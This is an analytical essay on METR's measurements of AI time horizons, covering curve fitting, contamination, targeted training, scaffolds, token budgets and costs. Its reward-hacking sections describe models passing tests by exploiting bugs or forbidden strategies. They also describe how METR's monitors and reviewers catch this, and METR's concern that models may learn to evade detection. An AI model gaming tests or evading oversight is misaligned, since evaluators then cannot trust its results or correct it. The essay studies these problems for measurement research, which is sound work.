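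Models 1 and 2 both did better than the baseline on all 12. Most of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes from the pooled results. For the strongest AI models, the three methods gave nearly the same curves.

The improvement comes from a bend in f. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but it rises nearly linearly below and above that range. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some of the six models in the flat stretch, the new 50% horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

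The flat stretch may be partly due to baseliners spending much of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading instructions and working out how to submit answers. If a 15-minute task takes longer than a 5-minute one largely because of reading time, the difference in length may have little to do with how hard the tasks are for an AI. The flat stretch would then be peculiar to short tasks and unlikely to recur among long ones.

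### When the models crossed the flat stretch

The range from 2 to 30 minutes covers 3.9 doublings. GPT-3.5 was below this range, with a horizon of 36 seconds, but the first GPT-4 was within it in March 2023. By METR's figures, OpenAI's o1 was the first model to exceed 30 minutes, in December 2024.

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) refits METR's data with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never becomes more likely as tasks get longer. The fitted curve can therefore stay flat over a range of task lengths. The table compares the resulting horizons with METR's.

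| Model | Release | METR, TH1.1 | Gulyas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 19 minutes | 46.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes | 1.0 hour |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |

The flat stretch probably didn't produce the speed-up, because growth was faster after the models had crossed it. METR's horizon doubled every 184 days during the crossing, from GPT-4 to o1. In the following year, from o1 to GPT-5.2, it doubled every 110 days, or about every 120 if METR's later correction took a full 20% off GPT-5.2's horizon. All of that later growth was above 30 minutes, where each doubling takes about the same increase in ability. If doublings in the flat stretch took a smaller increase,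 the horizons overstate how fast ability grew in 2023 and 2024 and understate the later speed-up.

The flat stretch could matter more for the second half of 2024. Between GPT-4o in May and o1 in December, METR's horizon doubled about every 70 days. This faster growth helps explain why trend lines starting in 2024 are so steep, with a doubling time of 89 days on TH1.1. Without it, the doubling time is closer to the 110 to 120 days of the following year.

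Even this may overstate the effect on METR's own chart. Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities from Model 2, which do not depend on converting difficulty back into time, and rescaled them to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The fit had an R² of 0.996 and was visibly closer than the fit with Model 2's own horizons. Because METR's horizons range from two seconds to about 16 hours, this R² still leaves a typical mismatch of about a quarter of a doubling. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 was 2.9 doublings, much larger than that mismatch, so most of it was a real rise in ability as the test measures it.

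METR's method draws a straight line through the flat stretch and uses a model's results on tasks of every length. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the method may in effect measure ability on the test, expressed in minutes, rather than the human time at which success actually falls to one half. This makes the individual horizons of 2024 less accurate but keeps the bend in f from distorting the trend.

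A method that follows the bend exaggerates the leap instead. In Gulyas's figures, the horizon rose from 3.7 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 46.5 minutes for o1-preview in September, doubling every 43 days. From o1 to GPT-5.2 it doubled about every 141 days, which is slower than METR's figures imply for the same year but still much faster than the long-run doubling time of 196 days. From March 2023 to December 2025 as a whole, Gulyas's doubling time is about 130 days, close to METR's.

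The flat stretch can therefore explain some of the very fast growth of late 2024, and more of it if horizons are estimated from a curve that bends, but it cannot explain the growth from half an hour to many hours. Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth in METR's data "entirely empirical" and say they do not challenge it.

### The join between the short and long tasks

Lewis has another explanation for the acceleration, which Nguyen and Fithian's results don't rule out. It may come from the switch from single-step SWAA tasks to longer HCAST tasks. If an HCAST task is a chain of single steps, small differences in reliability on each step become large differences in how often models complete the task. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step chain 36% of the time, while one that gets 98% right, only three percentage points more, completes it 67% of the time.

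HCAST tasks would then have higher discrimination than SWAA tasks, and steady progress would look faster once models moved from SWAA to HCAST. Lewis finds that scores begin to rise faster at about 25%, close to where models have finished the SWAA tasks. Models 1 and 2 use the same slope for every task, so their ability estimates could be distorted in the same way. METR lists giving each task its own discrimination among the changes it has not tried.

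The join between SWAA and the longer tasks could make growth before GPT-4 look too slow relative to later growth. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 the horizon doubled roughly every nine months, and those models' successes came almost entirely from SWAA. But the join is unlikely to explain the later acceleration, from a doubling every 184 days up to o1 to one every 110 to 120 days afterwards. GPT-4 had already solved nearly all the SWAA tasks in March 2023, more than a year before rapid growth began, so the acceleration arose almost entirely within the longer tasks.

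### What longer tasks would have to show

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in the same straight line beyond 30 hours, the length of TH1.1's longest tasks. The shape of f matters directly for the measured doubling time. If ability grows at a steady rate r, then

doubling time = β × (slope of f) / r

where the slope is the extra difficulty per doubling of human time. If f became half as steep beyond 30 hours, steady progress that had doubled the horizon every 131 days would start to double it every 66. If f became twice as steep, the same progress would give a doubling time of 262 days and look like a slowdown.

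Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for detecting such changes. One shows every task's estimated difficulty against its human time, with f drawn through the points. Human time remains a useful guide to difficulty only if f keeps rising steeply enough to stand out from the scatter. For comparison, they draw a line at which human time would account for half the variation in difficulty. A doubling represents the same gain as before only if f also has about the same slope beyond 30 hours as between 30 minutes and 30 hours.

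Their other plot shows how the chance of success has changed from one AI model to the next, with separate curves on a log-odds scale for 15-second, 1-minute, 4-minute, 15-minute, 1-hour, 4-hour and 16-hour tasks. In Model 2, the 4-minute and 15-minute curves almost coincide, because an AI model that can do tasks of one length can usually do tasks of the other. On a set with longer tasks, the 64-hour curve should lie about as far below the 16-hour curve as the 16-hour curve lies below the 4-hour curve. METR's shared-slope curve cannot be used for this check, because it spaces the lines evenly regardless of the data.

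TH2 is the obvious place to look because it has tasks of up to about 200 hours. The range from 30 to 200 hours covers only 2.7 doublings, so estimating the slope there will take many unrelated tasks, including some that the best models fail. Most of the human times for the longest tasks are also estimates, and random errors in them would make f look flatter than it is. If the estimators judged a task's length partly by how hard it looked for an AI, the points could fall on a straight line even if real working time had little to do with difficulty. A convincing check therefore needs at least some tasks of more than 30 hours that people have completed under timed conditions.

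## Contamination, targeted training and reward hacking

A pass on one of METR's tasks doesn't always show that a model has the ability the task was meant to test. The model may have seen the task or its solution in training (contamination). Its developer may have trained it intensively on similar tasks (targeted training). Or the model may have passed the scoring program's checks without doing the task as intended (reward hacking).

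Contamination and reward hacking inflate the measured time horizon even for the kind of task METR tests. Targeted training does improve the model at those tasks, so the measured horizon and its growth rate can be accurate for them but still be a poor guide to other work.

If these three effects inflated every model's time horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but all three have probably grown. As abstractapplic pointed out, a later model's training data can only contain more of the test tasks than an earlier model's. Companies have trained much more heavily on automatically checked programming tasks since 2024. More capable models are also likely to be better at finding weaknesses in a scoring program.

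By the earlier relation between success rates and horizons, even five percentage points of unearned success near the 50% point lengthen a horizon like GPT-5's by 28%, or about a third of a doubling. If that advantage grew from zero over one year, METR would measure a doubling time of 131 days when the true one was 150 days.

### Public and private tasks

METR checked for contamination in its March 2026 note by recalculating horizons without the public tasks. The instructions and solutions are public for 34 of TH1.1's 228 tasks (15%): one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. The public listings include a request that developers not train on these tasks.

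METR reports that leaving out the public tasks generally changed 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, up or down. A 10% change is about a seventh of a doubling, and the best horizon doubled more than seven times between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Contamination from the public tasks can therefore explain very little of that growth.

Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40% without the public tasks, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The table shows the public tasks that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did not complete on every attempt.

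| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: local research | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

On the four RE-Bench tasks, average success rose from 25% to 97%. Few other tasks are as long, so these results strongly affect where the curve reaches 50%.

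Such a jump on public tasks looks suspicious. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. In RE-Bench tasks, a model must get the best possible result on some measure, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimisation tasks that Anthropic gave it. METR suspects that the fall mostly reflects how much a few tasks can move a horizon. That seems likelier than contamination, although simple checks could miss subtler help, such as a remembered hint about which approach works.

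Whatever the cause, these few tasks account for much of the apparent burst of growth at the end of TH1.1. The published horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling time of about 56 days. Using Opus 4.6's horizon on private tasks only, and leaving Opus 4.5's unchanged, the doubling time is about 131 days, the same as TH1.1's doubling time since 2023. Changing Opus 4.5's horizon by up to 10% in either direction would put this estimate between roughly 100 and 175 days. When METR also corrected for errors in the human times, Opus 4.6's private-only horizon fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the published interval.

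The 80% horizons changed more, and for many recent models they became somewhat shorter without the public tasks. Contamination would have this effect, but so would public tasks that happened to be easy for their length. If the public tasks are merely easy, models trained before those tasks were published should also do better on them than on private tasks of the same length.

### How private the private tasks are

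METR sorts HCAST tasks into four levels of privacy. At the strictest level, only METR has seen and used the task. At the other three, the problem is online, the solution is also online, or the online solution looks especially easy to memorise. Even the strictest label depends on trusting the task's author. abstractapplic, who wrote a task with that label, notes that METR would have had little chance of discovering any reuse of the idea elsewhere.

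Only 32 of TH1.0's 170 tasks were HCAST tasks at the strictest level. abstractapplic recalculated the trend using these and the SWAA tasks. The forecast date for a one-month horizon became half a year later when the trend included all models, and two years later when it included only models since GPT-4o. A delay is what one would expect from contamination. abstractapplic's task dates from April 2024, so no model before GPT-4o could have been trained on it, and the trend seemed to steepen around GPT-4o.

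Thomas Kwa replied that a similar check gave a doubling time of roughly eight months instead of seven. If contamination caused the whole difference, then by the earlier formula for errors tied to release dates, it inflated measured horizons by a factor that doubles every 56 months. Over six years that factor would reach about 2.4, while measured horizons grew roughly 1,300-fold.

However, the 80% interval for the date of a one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047 when SWAA and RE-Bench were excluded. Kwa estimated that having fewer tasks and a shorter span of usable models together made the error on the trend about seven times larger. The strictly private tasks were therefore too few to show whether contamination had affected growth since GPT-4o.

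METR's own testing could also leak tasks, since a model's provider receives the task instructions. For its private tasks, METR requires that providers retain no data.

### Training aimed at the kind of task

A developer can prepare a model for the test tasks without having them. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* points out that the HCAST paper describes the subject of each task, in order of length. Most of the tasks around one to four hours, the range in which TH1.0 had only 14, were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could generate similar exercises or buy them from a data vendor.

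One extra success among 14 tasks raises the success rate by 7 percentage points. If the horizon depended on those tasks alone, it would lengthen by about 40%, or half a doubling. The real effect is smaller because METR's curve also uses results on shorter and longer tasks.

shash42 did not accuse any company of aiming at METR's chart. Companies have other reasons to train for these subjects, and OpenAI had openly targeted such skills with its Codex models. shash42's worry was that METR measures exactly the work that developers are trying hardest to improve, so its results may not carry over to anything else.

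One reader replied that the evidence for exponential growth includes six years of measurements and similar trends on other datasets. Another answered that the early measurements are weak evidence of the recent rate, and called it absurd to base the key part of the result on 14 tasks. Preparing models for tasks of one to four hours cannot have produced the growth since 2019, but it could have distorted the growth measured in 2025.

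GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half on TH1.1, the larger task set that METR introduced five months after the model's release. It should have fallen if OpenAI had prepared GPT-5 narrowly for TH1.0's tasks. But the added tasks also came from HCAST and covered similar subjects, and the long ones may have been easier for their length. The result is therefore evidence against narrow preparation for particular tasks, but not against heavy training on this type of task in general.

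### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Developers may train heavily in this way without aiming to do well on METR's test. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, such as METR's. In January 2026, Kwa noted that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than developers build for training, which is hard.

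Targeted training lets a model do work that it couldn't do before, so the improvement isn't cheating, but it isn't general progress either. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in programming and mathematics, and says it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) made a similar distinction, calling the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

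Suppose the horizon doubled every 110 days on checkable work and every 212 days on everything else. The ratio between the two horizons would grow threefold in one year and ninefold in two. METR's doubling time would still be correct for its own tasks, but forecasts that applied it to the other kind of work would overestimate the horizon by more each year.

Reinforcement learning has not lengthened horizons as abruptly as some people expected. ryan_greenblatt, who had thought very fast progress possible in 2025, judged in August that progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. The faster growth has also lasted. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after TH1.1 came out, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of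 compute spending. TH2's central rate in November 2026 was still about tenfold a year.

### How METR handles reward hacking

In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits.

METR now runs each task six times per model and looks for cheating after the runs are complete. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and METR's staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR normally counts cheating as failure.

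That practice can make a horizon too short, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Let c be the share of attempts in which the model cheats, and s its success rate in the others. If r is the share of the cheating attempts in which it would have succeeded honestly, its true success rate is

p = (1 − c)s + cr

METR's standard practice sets r to 0. Counting the attempts as successes sets r to 1, and discarding them assumes r equals s. The choice made a very large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

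| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or about twenty months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. But the range is wide mainly because the horizon was close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so a few disputed runs can decide whether the success curve falls to 50% within the tested range. Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

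METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but a result that METR interprets using the trend is not independent evidence for the trend.

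The evidence for an earlier case in 2026 is weaker. In an AI-generated article for gentic.news, Smith put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours with hacks counted as failures, and attributed the model's higher score to gaming the test. The lower figure is roughly level with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Strict scoring can therefore make a newer model look no better than an older one.

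### Which way hacking bends the trend

Reviewers may also miss some of the hacks, and these count as successes. If they miss a share m, the error in the measured success rate is

δ = c(m − r)

Reward hacking makes the measured horizon too long only if the share of hacks that reviewers miss is larger than the share of hacked tasks the model could have solved honestly. Suppose a model hacks in 10% of its attempts near the 50% point, and could have solved half of those tasks honestly. If reviewers miss one hack in five and count the rest as failures, the measured success rate is three percentage points too low. With a slope of 0.81, this makes the measured horizon about 14% too short.

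The error may go the other way on the longest tasks. If a model hacks mainly when it has no honest solution, r is close to zero and every hack that reviewers miss lengthens the measured horizon. More frequent hacking could therefore make measured growth slower or faster than real growth, depending on how well reviewers catch hacks and how hard the tasks are.

METR warned in June that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, they might have learned to evade detection, so a fall in detected cheating would not prove that models cheat less. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence the rate of cheating.

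### Tests that would separate the explanations

The best test for contamination is to write new tasks, keep them secret, and give them to both old and new models. For each model, METR could divide its horizon on the old tasks by its horizon on the new ones. If the new tasks were harder at every length, this ratio would be higher by about the same factor for every model. If contamination had inflated recent results, the ratio would be higher for newer models. How fast it rose from older to newer models would show how much of the measured growth to subtract.

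New tasks on familiar subjects would not reveal whether models had been trained for that type of task, because such training also improves performance on unseen examples. METR would also need tasks on subjects that developers have had less reason to train for, and experts would have to judge some of the solutions.

| Comparison | Contamination | Targeted training | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
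| New secret tasks, familiar subjects | newer models lose ground | little change | little change if the scoring has similar weaknesses |
| New secret tasks, unfamiliar subjects | newer models lose ground | newer models lose ground | little change if the scoring has similar weaknesses |
| Old tasks, with experts checking every solution | little change | little change | newer models lose ground if reviewers had missed hacks |

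A small set of tasks would not be enough. With 50 unrelated tasks near each model's horizon, and independent errors, the ratio between two models' horizons is uncertain by a factor of 2.6 either way. A comparison of models two years apart would therefore not detect an inflation that doubles every two years. With 200 tasks near each horizon, the uncertainty falls to a factor of 1.6, which is small enough to detect that inflation, leaving aside the error in the old measurements. METR would need somewhat fewer tasks in practice because models share much of their error.

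Reward hacking allows a more direct experiment. METR could close the loophole in each affected task and run the model again. The model's new success rate would be an estimate of r, so METR would no longer have to choose between 11, 71 and 270 hours. To estimate m, METR could add runs with known hacks to the ones it checks and count how many hacks it misses.

Secret tasks are hardest to supply for the newest models. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. TH2 has longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues could test for contamination by running the same old and new models on TH1.1 and TH2, at lengths that both sets cover.

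## Experiments that change the scaffold, the budget or the reasoning

Even when a model passes an unfamiliar task without cheating, the result depends partly on how METR ran the model. Each point on METR's chart reflects a model together with its scaffold, its token budget and the reasoning it writes out before acting, and all of these have changed since 2019. David Rein told AXRP that GPT-2 fails completely in the loop of thinking and tool use that METR gives current models, so METR had to test it differently. Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years the models grew 4,000-fold in size and the amount of text they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold.

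Changes to the scaffold, budget or reasoning make the growth rate a distorted measure of the models themselves only if newer models have had more help or benefit more from the same help.

### How METR prepares a model

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, separate from the test tasks. It uses these to choose a scaffold and make any changes needed to prevent spurious failures. It then runs the model on the test tasks, with limits on time and on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

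After the runs, METR checks whether the token budget was large enough. It recalculates the horizon for a range of smaller budgets, counting every run that hadn't finished within the smaller budget as a failure. If the horizon stops rising well before the full budget, extra tokens would probably have added little. A jump at the end suggests that the model was still working and submitted an answer only because it was running out of tokens. METR might have stopped GPT-5 too early, so it published a chart of these recalculated horizons for that model.

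The procedure is meant to measure the best each model can do, not to test all models under equal conditions. For two of the models in their paper, Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffold, and they treat measured horizons as lower bounds. This approach is suitable for estimating what the best available system can do, but it makes the trend harder to interpret, because a model that got more tuning, or happened to suit METR's scaffolds, will look better than comparable models.

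### Changing the scaffold

When METR switched to TH1.1, it changed its set of tasks and moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of these two changes, METR compared five models on the old TH1.0 tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect.

| Model | Horizon under Vivaria | Horizon under Inspect |
|---|---|---|
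| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The largest difference is a factor of 1.5. A task-by-task comparison, which can detect smaller differences than a comparison of horizons, showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR attributes this to the two models being somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

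The differences hardly change the growth rate. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days under Vivaria and every 102 days under Inspect. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o, whose two horizons were only a minute apart on the TH1.1 tasks. The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 also barely differed on those tasks.

Both versions used METR's scaffolds, though, and developers have put far more work into their own scaffolds. In February, METR (2026) compared its scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice before each step, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

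Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR randomly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. Programmers mostly use these products interactively, but METR's test has no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of a task that allowed only a few queries to a function, the model in Claude Code used most of them in a script that did not print the answers.

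Two models are too few to rule out moderate differences, and METR thought its versions of the two products could still be improved. It doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a model trained for Codex, would have more than twice GPT-5's horizon. Even a twofold effect would change the trend only modestly. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, METR's horizon doubled about every 151 days. If better scaffolds had accounted for one of those doublings, improvements in the models alone would have doubled the horizon every 179 days.

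The comparison doesn't show how much scaffolds have improved since 2023, because METR ran only recent versions of the four. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to estimate the contribution of scaffolds from the results of a public leaderboard. They note that scaffolds have become much more complex since 2023, and that the data are too coarse to separate the effects of a scaffold's parts. A better test would be to run a 2025 model in a 2023 scaffold. In METR's early results, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which suggests that using one scaffold for all models would favour some of them.

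### Larger token budgets

METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. It repeated the test of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million tokens because the curve had not clearly flattened, but the larger budget barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that varied token budgets across several kinds of test. It covered three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models had the same scaffold, prompts and token budgets, with reasoning set to high effort. When a run grew too long for a model's memory, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier steps. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level that published evaluations typically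 use.

| Test | Budget raised from | to | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond typical levels does little to improve scores on software tests. The table makes that conclusion look stronger than it is, because the software budgets less than doubled while the FrontierMath budget rose tenfold. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is about 9 points on TerminalBench, not far below FrontierMath's, but only about 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit.

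The earlier relation between success rates and horizons, with GPT-5's slope, implies that a 9-point gain would lengthen a horizon by a little over half and a 1-point gain by about 5%. Neither test measures time horizons, so this is only a rough guide to METR's tasks. A budget ten times larger might add between almost nothing and two-thirds of a doubling.

The comparison between generations is more informative about the trend. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six tests compared, which included a set of cybersecurity contests. They also solved those tasks more reliably on every test except one of medical questions, and used fewer tokens on four of the six. Models therefore kept improving without a new scaffold or a larger budget, although the study gives no doubling time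 to compare with METR's. The setup was also generous, because a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and in half the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right.

A fixed budget can also bias the trend. In a FrontierMath test with only 12 problems, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while most later models kept improving as the budget grew. A limit that is ample for an old model may therefore cut a new one short, so that measured growth is too slow. Yet the UK AI Security Institute, quoted in a July note by METR (2026) on ways to measure capability, needed a cap of 2.5 million tokens because success rates without it were too high to calculate time horizons. Horizons measured under such a cap can still be used to compare models, but their level depends on the cap.

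### What an agent costs beside a person

If longer horizons require ever more spending, METR's trend could rise faster than the horizons people can afford to use. Ord proposed tracking a model's hourly cost, which is the cost of running it on a task at its 50% horizon divided by the time a human needs for that task. By this measure, an agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a human two hours costs $10 an hour, even if the agent finishes in ten minutes.

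METR doesn't publish such a figure. Its total spending on a model can't be used instead, because METR gives some models just enough tokens to reach their best performance and others many times more than they need. Ord used METR's chart of horizon against budget for GPT-5 and several other models. On each curve he marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, beyond which a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by less than 1%.

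At their most cost-effective, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities, with Grok 4 rising to $13 an hour and o3 to $350. For GPT-5, Ord read off about $13 an hour at 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours.

Suppose an agent's attempt costs a, a person would charge H for the same task, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Someone who tries the agent first and pays the person only if it fails can expect to spend

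a + (1 − p)H

This costs less than going straight to the person only when a is less than pH. At a model's 50% horizon, the agent must therefore cost less than half as much as the person, even if checking its work is free.

| | 45-minute task | 2-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at $120 an hour | $90 | $240 |
| One attempt by GPT-5, on Ord's figures | $10 | $240 |
| GPT-5 first, then the engineer if it fails | $55 | $360 |

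On these figures, using GPT-5 would save money on the shorter task but waste it on the longer one. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend is partly due to unsustainable spending.

The costs in the table are probably much too high for GPT-5. Ord himself was puzzled by the figures for OpenAI's models, which METR had estimated from the prices of the older o1. The calculation also treats the budget in METR's chart as the cost of a task, when it is the most the model may spend on any task. A two-hour horizon depends partly on successes at tasks of four hours or more, which need a high budget, while most two-hour tasks use only a fraction of it. In METR's public data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median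 cost of $1.29, around 1% of the engineer's pay.

Rein had given a similar answer in September 2025, when the AXRP interviewer asked whether progress came from spending more. METR's usual limit was then about 8 million tokens, which on the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying a qualified person. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using extra compute, and thought it would then be very important to measure cost and success together.

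### Horizons at a fixed cost

The effect of spending on the growth rate depends on how much a larger budget helps. Suppose h = A × x^ε, where x is the spending per attempt, A is what the model can do with a given sum, and ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each extra 1% of spending. Growth rates then add as they did for errors tied to release dates:

1/(measured doubling time) = 1/(doubling time at fixed spending) + ε/(doubling time of spending)

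At Ord's saturation point, ε is 0.1. If spending per attempt had doubled each time the horizon did, TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 would become 146 days at fixed spending. The rough conversions from SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench give ε values of about 0.02 and 0.19, and doubling times of 134 and 162 days. Spending can matter much more when budgets are tight. At the sweet spot ε is 1, so an evaluator who moved from tight budgets to generous ones could produce considerable growth in measured horizons without any improvement in the models.

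"Fixed cost" can mean a fixed sum or a fixed share of the human's pay. A share makes more sense for a measure that covers both short and long tasks, because a cap of $10 per task would equal an engineer's whole pay for a five-minute task but less than 1% of the pay for a twelve-hour one. With a cap of 1/32 of the engineer's pay, the agent may spend up to $7.50 on a two-hour task.

METR's public data contain enough token counts for a calculation of this kind. For models released since 2024, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at anything from a quarter to one thirty-second of the human's pay. Successful runs near each model's horizon typically cost about 3% of that pay, with no upward trend. The prices are approximate, the scaffolds differed between models, and models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks, but these weaknesses could hide a rising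 trend only if they changed over time. The calculation suggests that rising hourly costs did not produce the recent growth, and it is better evidence on that question than Ord's reading of one chart.

Tokens are not always the main expense. In another July note, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. It tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

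Six agent runs, all starting from the same record-holding program, cost more than $10,000 in total, and experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their final programs again, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which is what human contributors would spend to achieve a gain of just over 1%.

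This is a small but direct example of newer models achieving more per dollar. It could overstate their advantage, since METR couldn't tell whether developers had trained them on NanoGPT or whether they had already been exposed to later records. METR also explains that a time horizon doesn't need a stated budget when the agent stops improving at a cost far below the human's. If agents keep improving until they cost as much as a person would, a time horizon will no longer mean much without a stated budget.

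### Horizons without written reasoning

*Think Fast*, from June 2026, removes one of these aids by measuring horizons when models must answer without writing out any reasoning. These horizons doubled roughly every year, or every 319 days with longer tasks added. Horizons therefore grow even without written reasoning, though much more slowly than on METR's test.

This difference gives a tentative way to divide up METR's trend. If a horizon is the product of what a model can do without written reasoning and a boost from reasoning and tools, the growth rates of the two add. If the whole horizon doubles every 131 days and the part without reasoning doubles every 319 to 365 days, the boost would have to double every 204 to 222 days. Reasoning and tools would then account for around 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

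That division would be sound only if both measurements used the same tasks. Much of METR's software work involves running a program, reading the error and trying again, which no model can do in a single answer. The boost also reflects better reasoning as well as the use of more tokens. Developers train models to reason well in writing, and a model that makes better use of the same number of tokens has improved. Some of the slower growth may also be caused by the restriction itself, if newer models rely more on written reasoning and so lose more without it.

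*Think Fast* makes models answer at once, which limits how long they can think in text but doesn't hold the amount of computing constant, either. A larger model does more computing for every token, so its short answer can take more computing than a smaller model's.

### Old and new models under the same conditions

The decisive experiment would run models of different ages on the same tasks under the same sets of conditions, and calculate a doubling time for each set. McFadyen and colleagues came closest, but their models span only ten months and their tests don't rate tasks by how long people take to complete them.

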